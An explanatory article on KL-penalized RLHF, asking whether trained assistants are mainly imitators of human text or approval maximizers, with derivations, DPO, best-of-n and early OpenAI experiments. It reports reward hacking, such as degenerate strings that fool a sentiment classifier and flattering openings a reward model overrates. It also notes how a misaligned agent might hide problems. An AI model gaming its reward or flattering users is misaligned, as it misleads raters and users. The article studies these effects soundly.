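# KL-regularized RLHF: human imitation adjusted toward rater approval

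## The claim and how a language model assistant is trained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a language model, a program that predicts text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce the preferred kinds of answer. OpenAI built ChatGPT this way, and other large developers adopted versions of the method.

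It is easy to conclude from that description that the product is a machine for winning approval, one that would write anything at all if raters liked it enough. A competing view holds that the assistant is still mainly an imitator of human writing. It produces what a helpful, well-informed person might plausibly have written, and the training on approval only shifts the odds among those plausible answers. On this view the shift stays mild because developers usually add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from where it started. (KL stands for Kullback and Leibler, the mathematicians behind the underlying measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.)

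The view runs together three claims that one can test separately:

1. Most of the assistant's behaviour comes from imitation, first of human text in general and then of example answers. The natural test is to compare the same model before and after the training on approval.
2. The push toward approval is small. Testing this takes some measure of how far the push has moved the model.
3. The KL penalty is what keeps the push small. Here the test is to weaken the penalty, train again and see what happens.

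Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, if a model stays close to its starting point only because its developers stopped training early, the first two claims hold and the third fails. An adjustment might also be small by every statistical measure yet account for the one trait that users notice.

### One request through four stages

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the standard description of the training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One of their sample prompts, "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", will serve as an example.

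The first stage is pretraining. A base model learns from a vast quantity of mostly human-written text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the career request, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. The output is a likely continuation of some document that begins with those words, and there are many kinds of document that might. It could be five ideas. It could also be four more exercises from the same self-help worksheet, or a forum post whose writer goes on to complain about a manager. By the standard of next-token prediction none of these is a mistake. (Whether such prediction amounts to imitating people is a further question.)

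Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this down. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write answers to prompts. For the career request, a contractor would write five decent ideas. The model then trains on these demonstrations, still by predicting the next token, but on about 13,000 prompts with answers instead of text from the internet. Afterwards it assigns most of its probability to text that resembles a contractor's answer, and the worksheet and the complaining forum post become rare.

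Next comes the reward model. Labelers see between four and nine answers to the same prompt and rank them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the data accumulate quickly. The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model with its last layer removed, and learns to output a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. With $K$ answers per prompt, training minimizes

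$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\;E\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Only differences matter. If a list of concrete career ideas scores one point above a vague list, the model is predicting that a labeler would choose the concrete list about 73% of the time. With a two-point gap the figure is 88%.

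The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on some labelers' choices and tested them on other labelers, whose choices the models predicted with 69.6% accuracy. So the score is a rough estimate of one group's taste. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it a proxy and adds that even a nearly perfect reward model would at best correlate with how well a chatbot serves its users.

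In the last stage, reinforcement learning, nobody labels anything. The model draws a complete answer to one of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The training maximizes the average of

$$r_\theta(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

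where $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the model in training, $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\beta$, the KL coefficient, sets the weight of the penalty. Averaged over the trained model's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, in units called nats. OpenAI's stated reason for including it was to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

Suppose training has made a certain warm, specific answer to the career request ten times as likely as it was under the SFT model. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 (a value picked for illustration) the penalty takes only 0.23 points off the answer's reward. Now suppose some odd string of text fools the reward model, and the SFT model would produce it once in a billion tries. If the trained model produces it nearly every time, the divergence is about 20.7 nats and the penalty is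 about 2.1 points. That is a large penalty on a scale where two points already mean a strong preference, but a large enough error in the reward model could still outweigh it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the whole step as an update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula for the resulting model follows from that description.

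### What the penalty holds the model close to

The KL penalty measures how far the fine-tuned model has moved from a fixed model called the reference policy. The reference policy is usually the SFT model, as it was in InstructGPT, but descriptions of the penalty are often imprecise about this. For instance, *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) says that the technique keeps the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one, which prevents reward hacking (earning high scores in unintended ways) and preserves the model's command of language.

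A policy that stays close to the reference policy imitates what a few dozen screened contractors wrote under OpenAI's instructions, as generalized by a model that had already learned to imitate people in general from internet text. The KL penalty doesn't measure how far SFT moved the policy from the base model. An assistant can therefore be within a few nats of its reference policy but far from the base model, so a low KL figure doesn't show that its output is close to ordinary human text.

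Reinforcement learning had lowered InstructGPT's results on some public language benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in further training on the original pretraining text, weighted by its own coefficient, $\gamma$. In their main models, two terms therefore counteracted the reward, one pulling the model toward the demonstrations and the other toward text in general.

The SFT stage also included some selection for approval. The SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by how well they predicted held-out demonstrations. OpenAI trained them for sixteen passes anyway, because longer training raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings, and it used the reward model to pick the final SFT version. This selection was weak, since it only chose among a few versions of an imitator, but it means that the reference policy was already shaped slightly by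 approval before reinforcement learning began.

### What "most" and "small" could mean

*LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) defends a claim similar to the first. It concerns what models can do, and the reinforcement learning it discusses uses verifiable rewards, from tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. The argument therefore applies to rater approval only by analogy. Part of the argument is that imitation gives the model something to learn from at every token, while reinforcement learning may provide one signal after a very long attempt. Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement learning took half of the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information that the model gains from training.

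A commenter objected that some bits matter far more than others. Knowing which pastry a certain Norwegian bakery is famous for takes up room in a model but has no bearing on its safety, whereas goals and dispositions might take up very little room and matter enormously. Byrnes broadly accepted this but pointed out that pretraining also supplies goal-like patterns. A base model will continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model can use tools, a continuation like that becomes an action. The objection still seems right, so counting bits cannot settle the first claim. Settling it requires finding out which training stage produced particular traits, such as a political opinion or a habit of flattery.

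Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, has given his view on the second claim. In his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that imitation learning "works nearly as well" for commercial purposes, and later added that people overestimate how much RLHF changes behaviour compared with the training that developers would otherwise have used. A critic replied that RLHF was roughly the only thing separating ChatGPT from GPT-3. Christiano answered that he had seen side-by-side comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 with supervised tuning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and that the differences were real but modest. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement. It also compares RLHF with good imitation rather than with a raw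 base model, so post-training as a whole may still have changed behaviour a great deal.

Even a small change can matter. In an appendix to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert argues that RLHF's early reputation as "just style transfer" undersells it, because style is central to what users get from an answer and improving it can also help capability.

### Approval and imitation in Christiano's early work

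The contrast between imitating people and seeking their approval is older than language model assistants. By the mid-2010s, Christiano was writing about these as two different ways to build a capable AI system without giving it a goal of its own.

*Approval directed agents*, published on Arbital (a website for explaining technical ideas), sets out Christiano's first answer. An AI system, Arthur, has a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the move that looks best to Hugh even if a better one exists, so its decisions can't be better than Hugh is able to recognize. But Christiano expected its failures to be mild. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly and somebody notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal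 would have a reason to hide the problem.

Christiano also recognized that Hugh will overrate some actions because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find exactly those actions. His remedy was to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that Hugh would disapprove of any step that searched for errors in his ratings. RLHF lacks this safeguard because it scores finished answers. It also replaces Hugh's long reflection with a reward model's prediction of a contractor's ranking. The worry about overrated actions applies fully to RLHF, which would produce an approval maximizer if that worry came true without limit.

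The alternative was to have the machine predict what its user would do and then do that. Arbital's *Against mimicry* acknowledges the great attraction of this "copycat", that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", but shows how that guarantee fails. Suppose a person stacks blocks in about three seconds, succeeding 95% of the time and otherwise knocking the pile over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the same blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By several natural measures, including KL divergence, the robot's best imitation is to knock the blocks over every time.

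In the direction that RLHF uses, a robot that always fails has a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.05)$, about 3 nats, from the human. The human never succeeds slowly, so giving slow success any probability makes the divergence infinite. A language model in RLHF avoids this problem because its reference policy gives every string of text a nonzero probability, and because a reward can offset the divergence penalty. RLHF can therefore favor an answer that people would seldom write but would much prefer to read.

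### Meeting halfway

Christiano tried to combine the two ideas in a different way. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* starts from the observation that approval seems suited to weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation to very powerful ones, which can copy a human. Real systems would probably be strong in some respects and weak in others, and might be able to manipulate the user but not to imitate them. This combination is the worst one for both methods, and Christiano wanted a procedure with the benefits of each.

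His proposal is a game with a third player, Eva, an AI system that sees two outputs and has to guess which came from Hugh and which from Arthur. Arthur's only aim is to pass for Hugh. Hugh must always complete the task, and within that limit he tries to pass for Arthur. In the block example, Hugh would learn to stack slowly, because both of them can succeed that way. Arthur ends up with what Christiano calls the intersection of their abilities, which can be less than either has alone. If Hugh could only walk and Arthur could only crawl, an agent limited to the intersection could not move at all. The game is designed so that no player optimizes for results in the world, and all the effort to do the task well comes from Hugh.

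KL-penalized RLHF also mixes imitation with human judgement, but its demonstrations are finished before reinforcement learning starts, and no contractor rewrites an answer to make it easier for the model to copy. Eva judges who produced an output, whereas a reward model estimates how much a rater would like it. RLHF therefore has a direct incentive to please the rater, which Christiano's game lacks. At a given $\beta$, enough extra reward can outweigh the KL penalty for any departure from the reference policy, while in the game any departure that Eva can detect loses. Christiano's scheme is stricter and much harder to run, since Hugh has to understand Eva's judgements well enough to adapt to them. RLHF shares its aim, which Christiano's *reward engineering* describes as combining the benefits of imitation and approval-direction.

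### Mild optimization

The imitation view attributes to RLHF what the alignment literature calls mild optimization, which means improving on a baseline by a limited amount instead of seeking the highest possible score. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists it among eight open research problems. The paper's example is a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips, which then uses every resource it can reach to make sure it has made 1,000. Asking for "good enough" doesn't reliably help. If the system must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physics allows, which would meet the requirement.

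Taylor and colleagues thought that regularization, the general practice of penalizing extreme solutions, was relevant, but they knew of nobody who had used it against excessive optimization, and it wasn't clear how to measure optimization. The KL penalty offers one candidate measure, the KL divergence in nats of the trained model from a reference policy that already behaves acceptably. A small divergence does not in general guarantee acceptable behaviour. Taylor and colleagues also remarked that many AI systems are mild optimizers only because they lack the resources to be anything else. The third claim should therefore be tested separately, because developers can keep assistants mild by keeping $\beta$ high enough if the penalty is the cause, but the mildness will fade as training improves if it comes from short training runs and weak optimizers.

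Imitators and approval maximizers tend to make different errors. An imitator's errors should resemble those of the people it learned from, such as common misconceptions, or bluffing when it doesn't know. An approval maximizer's errors are concentrated where the raters or the reward model are most mistaken, and more training makes it better at finding those places. Christiano argued, in an Arbital post on systems that copy or please their users, that even a crude model of a person is enough to tell that the person would neither do nor approve of something catastrophic. Ryan Carey replied in a comment that this seems true for actions drawn from something like the human range, but that a system optimizing over actions could still land on an extreme case nobody foresaw. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject a series of arguments that an advanced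 imitator of humans would threaten human extinction, but their conclusion likewise applies to today's assistants only to the extent that they are imitators.

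## What the KL penalty does to a choice among three answers

Suppose the request for five career ideas had only three possible answers. Answer A is a plain, competent list of the kind OpenAI's contractors usually wrote, and the reference policy gives it 70% of the time. Answer B has more concrete steps and comes up 29% of the time. Answer C, which comes up 1% of the time, is longer and warmer and opens by admiring the user's courage in asking. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, so it predicts that a labeler would pick C over A about 95% of the time.

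These numbers don't show whether C is a better answer. People may really like it, or the reward model may overrate compliments, and the arithmetic is the same either way. It is also the same for a real model, which chooses among far more than three texts.

### The objective and its solution

Write $\pi$ for the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference policy, whose probabilities are the prior. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, training tries to maximize

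$$J(\pi)=E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best possible policy in a few lines. Both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so they fit under one sum:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

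Now take $-\beta$ outside the sum and write $r(y)/\beta$ as the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The bracket becomes a single logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This would be a KL divergence, except that the terms under the fraction line don't add up to 1 over all the answers. Call their total $Z$ and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

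$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training can't change $Z$, which depends only on the prior, the rewards and $\beta$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. We get its probabilities by multiplying each answer's prior probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$ and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

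With $\beta=1$ the multipliers for A, B and C are 1, 2.72 and 20.1. The products are 0.70, 0.788 and 0.201, which sum to 1.689, and dividing by that sum gives 41.4%, 46.7% and 11.9%. Other values of $\beta$ give very different policies from the same prior and the same rewards:

| β | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 0.32 | 0 |
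| 2 | 57.2% | 39.1% | 3.7% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 41.4% | 46.7% | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 10.2% | 31.2% | 58.7% | 2.07 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 3.00 | 4.6 |

At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives C twelve times as often as the reference policy does, but C is still the rarest of the three answers. A policy that always gave C would earn 3 points and incur a penalty of 4.6, for a net score of −1.6, which is worse than the reference policy's 0.32. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for always giving C falls to less than half a point, and that policy is practically optimal.

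### β as an exchange rate

Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes $Z$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on the result:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

On this scale, the prior and the reward add, with the reward divided by $\beta$. Each extra point of reward raises an answer's log-odds against another answer by $1/\beta$ nats. An answer that is ten times rarer than another under the reference policy therefore needs $2.3\beta$ more points of reward to become equally likely.

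Answer C starts 4.25 nats behind A. The reward adds 3 nats at $\beta=1$, which leaves C behind, and 6 nats at $\beta=0.5$, which puts it ahead by almost six to one. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the exact value of $\beta$ at which any two answers tie. B overtakes A when $\beta$ falls below about 1.13, and C overtakes B at about 0.59. Between those values, the most likely answer is B, which is fairly common and fairly well liked. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the same calculation in a small simulation with two good answers, one scoring higher and the other more likely under the reference policy. They predicted that the preference would flip at $\beta\approx0.132$, and it flipped between their runs at 0.15 and 0.10.

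A value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used setting. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the reference policy. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and asks what $\beta$ would make 90% of answers correct. The required $\beta$ is 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half of the time. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the target percentage and calculate $\beta$ from it, since the percentage is easy to interpret.

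If two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero, so their relative odds are the same as under the reference policy at every setting of the KL penalty. Reward can make a group of equally scored answers more common, but their proportions within the group don't change.

The extremes of $\beta$ produce the two kinds of assistant that the imitation view contrasts. With infinite $\beta$, the multipliers are all 1 and the result is the pure imitator. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring answer approaches 1 and the result is an approval maximizer. Answers tied for the top score would share the probability in proportion to their priors, but a reward model that outputs a decimal number will hardly ever produce an exact tie. Whether the adjustment is mild therefore depends on the value of $\beta$, and the use of a KL penalty is not enough to show that an assistant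 was mildly adjusted.

### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the multiplication as Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results. Here the evidence is the supposition that the answer is good, and $e^{r/\beta}$ serves as the likelihood.

For the likelihood to be a probability, none of the rewards can be positive. Subtracting 3 from each reward ensures this and leaves the optimum unchanged. At $\beta=1$ the likelihoods are then 5.0% for A, 13.5% for B and 100% for C. If an inspector accepts answers with these probabilities, and the reference policy writes a new answer after each rejection, it takes about twelve tries on average to get an acceptance. The accepted answers are 41.4% A, 46.7% B and 11.9% C, as in the table.

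This is the best case for the imitation view, because the reference policy wrote every answer that comes out, and the reward only determined which ones were kept. But the inspector can be made as strict as one likes by lowering $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ he accepts about one B in 500 million and one A in ten trillion, so he usually waits about a hundred tries for a C. The likelihood at $\beta=0.1$ is the likelihood at $\beta=1$ raised to the tenth power, as though ten independent judges had all agreed with the reward model. There is only one reward model, so its errors are counted ten times too. In ordinary Bayesian inference, nobody is free to choose how much weight the evidence gets. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on settings of this kind, and that it doesn't yet explain the regular way in which reward rises with divergence in actual training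 runs.

They use this reading to explain why reward needs a counterweight. Without the KL term, the objective is just the average reward. In the example, any probability on A or B pulls that average below 3, so the best policy gives C every time. Better exploration doesn't prevent this. Neither does a better reward model, since the policy would give only C even if C were truly the best answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, and treats the KL term as an opposing pressure that developers have to tune carefully.

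Korbak's blog version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, describes a language model trained without a KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. The model ended up repeating "Paris" as often as it could, even though a single mention earned the full reward. Average reward alone didn't favor variety, since a thousand different sentences mentioning Paris score the same as one sentence repeated.

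Korbak, Perez and Buckley conclude from cases like this that the divergence, not reward maximization, accounts for the method's success. They argue that reward maximization degenerates without the divergence, while other techniques that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well. Their argument seems a sound explanation of why the output stays fluent. It gives less reason to think the model's choices stay human-like, because at a small $\beta$ the target distribution itself puts nearly all its probability on one answer. GX-Chen and colleagues make this point about diversity, arguing that a model that has collapsed onto one answer under weak regularization may have optimized its objective correctly.

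A commenter on the blog post raised a more basic objection. They wrote that the best action usually isn't random, that a model should pick whatever output looks best given what it knows, and that staying close to the original distribution felt like "more of a hack". If users want variety, they argued, developers should put it into the reward. Another commenter replied that this assumes people will eventually give good feedback on hard questions, such as whether a complicated answer is true. Anyone who doubts that has a reason to stay near existing human text, which gives some protection against optimizing for bad feedback. Korbak thought the disagreement came down to whether one wants a decision-maker acting in the world or a model of a distribution over texts. The prior is only a means to better decisions for the first purpose but has value of its own for the second, and the same mathematics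 applies to both.

### A reward hidden in the policy

The formula for $\pi^*$ also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the two policies are enough to recover the differences in reward between answers. At $\beta=1$, training multiplied C's probability by 11.9 and A's by 0.59. The logarithms of those factors are 2.48 and −0.52, and their difference is 3, which equals the gap between the two scores.

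Rafailov and colleagues turned this into a training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. A reward model learns from comparisons by way of score differences, so they replaced each score with the expression above. The $Z$ terms cancel. This is a great convenience, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text and is very expensive even to estimate. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy, the reference policy and the labelers' choices:

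$$\text{loss}=-E\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step makes the preferred answer $y_w$ more likely and the rejected answer $y_l$ less likely, relative to the reference policy. The steps are largest where the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is higher for $y_l$ than for $y_w$. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

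DPO has no separate KL term that a developer could switch off, since the reference policy and $\beta$ are built into the loss. But a DPO model can still move far from its reference. Suppose labelers chose C over A in every collected comparison. The loss then keeps falling as the ratio of C's probability to A's grows, and nothing in the formula stops that growth at a sensible value. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the match between the two methods as conditional on an implicit assumption. DPO's derivation also assumes that labelers choose according to the logistic formula and that the network can represent $\pi^*$.

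### Whether training reaches the optimum

Everything so far describes the best policy for the objective, but training starts from the reference policy, moves in small steps, and may stop before reaching the best one. By the last line of the derivation, a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible score by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. In the three-answer example, the reference policy is 0.20 points short at $\beta=1$ and 2.2 points short at $\beta=0.1$, so a run that ends early at $\beta=0.1$ leaves a model that imitates far more than the formula predicts.

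Training can also miss in the other direction. Dymetman distinguishes two causes. The network may be unable to represent the optimum, or the training algorithm may fail to find an optimum that the network can represent. He built a model small enough that he could calculate everything exactly. It generates sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first symbol when it generates the last.

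At small $\beta$, the ideal policy would spread its probability over all nine correct sequences roughly as the starting model did. But at $\beta=0.2$ the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at $\beta=0.1$ it put 97% on just one of them. Better compromises were available to the same model, but they gave more wrong answers. When $\beta$ is small, a slight gain in correctness outweighs a large loss of variety, and repeating one sequence is an easy way for a limited model to be correct.

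When Dymetman let the model see both earlier symbols, so that it could represent the ideal policy, training at small $\beta$ still collapsed. Starting from a solution found at a moderate $\beta$ reduced the problem considerably. He presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, and a three-symbol toy example is much simpler than a language model. Still, it shows that a KL penalty doesn't ensure that training preserves the reference policy's variety.

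Training also misses the optimum in experiments with real language models. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to write positive film reviews, a task where they knew the true reward and could measure divergence. DPO and PPO pursue the same objective, yet DPO earned more reward at every level of divergence, even when PPO used the true reward, so PPO must have stopped short of the best trade-off between reward and divergence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) reports summarization and dialogue runs with different KL coefficients. Final reward did not rise steadily with divergence from the SFT policy, which suggests that the runs' endpoints were quite noisy.

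Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, pointed out in the discussion of Korbak's post that developers can sometimes drop the KL term. PPO limits how much the policy changes at each update, and with suitable tuning that alone can control the drift. The formula for $\pi^*$ may be a poor description of a model trained that way. Developers need to measure the divergence to find out how far a model has moved.

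### Best-of-n and the price of certainty

Best-of-n sampling is a convenient comparison for a measured divergence, because it changes a model's output without any training. It draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

To calculate how far this moves the distribution, rank all possible answers by score and let $u$ be the fraction that score below a given answer. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of $n$ draws, an answer at rank $u$ is $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the answers kept gives

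$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=16$ this is 1.84 nats, and for $n=1{,}000$ it is 5.91. Once $n$ is large, each doubling adds only about 0.69 nats.

This expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Researchers had long used it as the exact value. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, for any $n$. In the three-answer example, the true values are 1.29 nats for $n=16$ and 4.60 for $n=1{,}000$. The formula is accurate when the model is very unlikely to write the same answer twice in $n$ draws, as is normally true for answers of a paragraph or more.

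Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected answer gets a higher reward than a fresh draw from the reference policy at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. For $n=16$ that limit is 94%, and long answers with distinct scores come close to it. A policy can therefore diverge from the reference by less than 2 nats and still produce answers that nearly always score higher than the reference policy's. Whether people would also prefer those answers depends on how well the reward model predicts human preferences among answers selected for high reward.

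A policy that always gives one particular answer has a divergence of $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is that answer's prior probability. Answer C has a prior of 1%, so always giving it produces a divergence of $\log 100$, the 4.6 nats in the bottom row of the table. Dymetman includes a short proof that $\log(1/p)$ is also the minimum divergence for a policy that gives only answers sharing some feature, where $p$ is now their combined prior probability. The policy reaches this minimum by keeping the answers' relative odds and multiplying each prior probability by $1/p$.

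So making a habit universal takes 3.0 nats of KL divergence if the reference policy shows it one time in twenty, and 13.8 if it shows it one time in a million, regardless of the answer's length. Spread over 300 tokens, the 4.6 nats for answer C come to about 0.015 per token, which would be hard to notice in a word-by-word comparison of the two models, even if answer C were harmful.

Even a mild preference can outweigh the KL penalty. Suppose that 5% of the reference policy's answers open with a compliment, and that labelers choose the complimentary version of an otherwise identical answer 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of half a point. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy opens with a compliment in 89% of its answers, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 2.3 nats.

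## From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

OpenAI first applied this method to a general-purpose language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), which trained GPT-2 on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a short excerpt from a novel by 24 tokens, which had to be positive and happy in one task and vividly descriptive in the other. The remaining two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and summarizing news articles.

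Labelers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The style tasks needed only about 5,000 of these choices, and models trained on 20,000 did no better. For the summaries, OpenAI collected 60,000. Labelers often disagreed. When two of them chose among the same four happy continuations, they picked the same one 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Ziegler and colleagues trained their style models without written demonstrations. The reference policy for these models was GPT-2 further trained on a large collection of novels. For the main summarization models, it was GPT-2 itself, adjusted to favor its more likely tokens. The KL penalty in these experiments therefore measured distance from a predictor of human text in general, whereas in InstructGPT it measured distance from a model of contractors' answers.

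### Fixing the coefficient or fixing the distance

For the summaries, Ziegler and colleagues simply chose a value of $\beta$, 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit. For the style tasks they chose the divergence instead, because runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the reference policy. They set a target of 10 nats for happy text and 6 nats for descriptive text, and let $\beta$ adjust during training:

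$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

If the KL divergence is above the target, $e_t$ is positive and $\beta$ rises by at most 2% per step. If it is below the target, $\beta$ falls and the reward counts for more relative to the KL penalty.

Ten nats is a sizable distance for 24 tokens. By the $\log(1/p)$ rule, it is enough for a policy to always produce a kind of continuation that the reference policy would write once in 22,000 tries, while six nats is enough for one that it would write once in 400. Yet the results still read like fiction. In one passage, three characters walk up to a police constable who is studying some papers. In the untrained model's continuation they ask to speak to an officer, while in the trained model's the constable stands up and smiles,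 obviously pleased to see them. Labelers preferred the trained model's text for 88% of the excerpts in the happy task and 86% in the descriptive one.

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the model in the region where the reward model's scores were still valid. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

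They show what happens without it in an experiment that replaced the human labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. With no penalty, the model continued unrelated passages with the same string, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier was 99.97% confident that such text was positive. Paying the model extra for unpredictability made the strings differ a little, but they were still gibberish, so the missing ingredient was resemblance to language and not randomness. (The classifier had learned from real reviews, so it had no reason to mark nonsense down. Human labelers who saw these outputs during training presumably would have.)

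### Copying, and why the starting point mattered

The summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which their developers hadn't asked for. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in the Reddit summaries and 98% in the news summaries. Ziegler and colleagues call the models "smart copiers" because they skipped greetings and other preamble before copying. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, compared with 6 from GPT-2 without fine-tuning.

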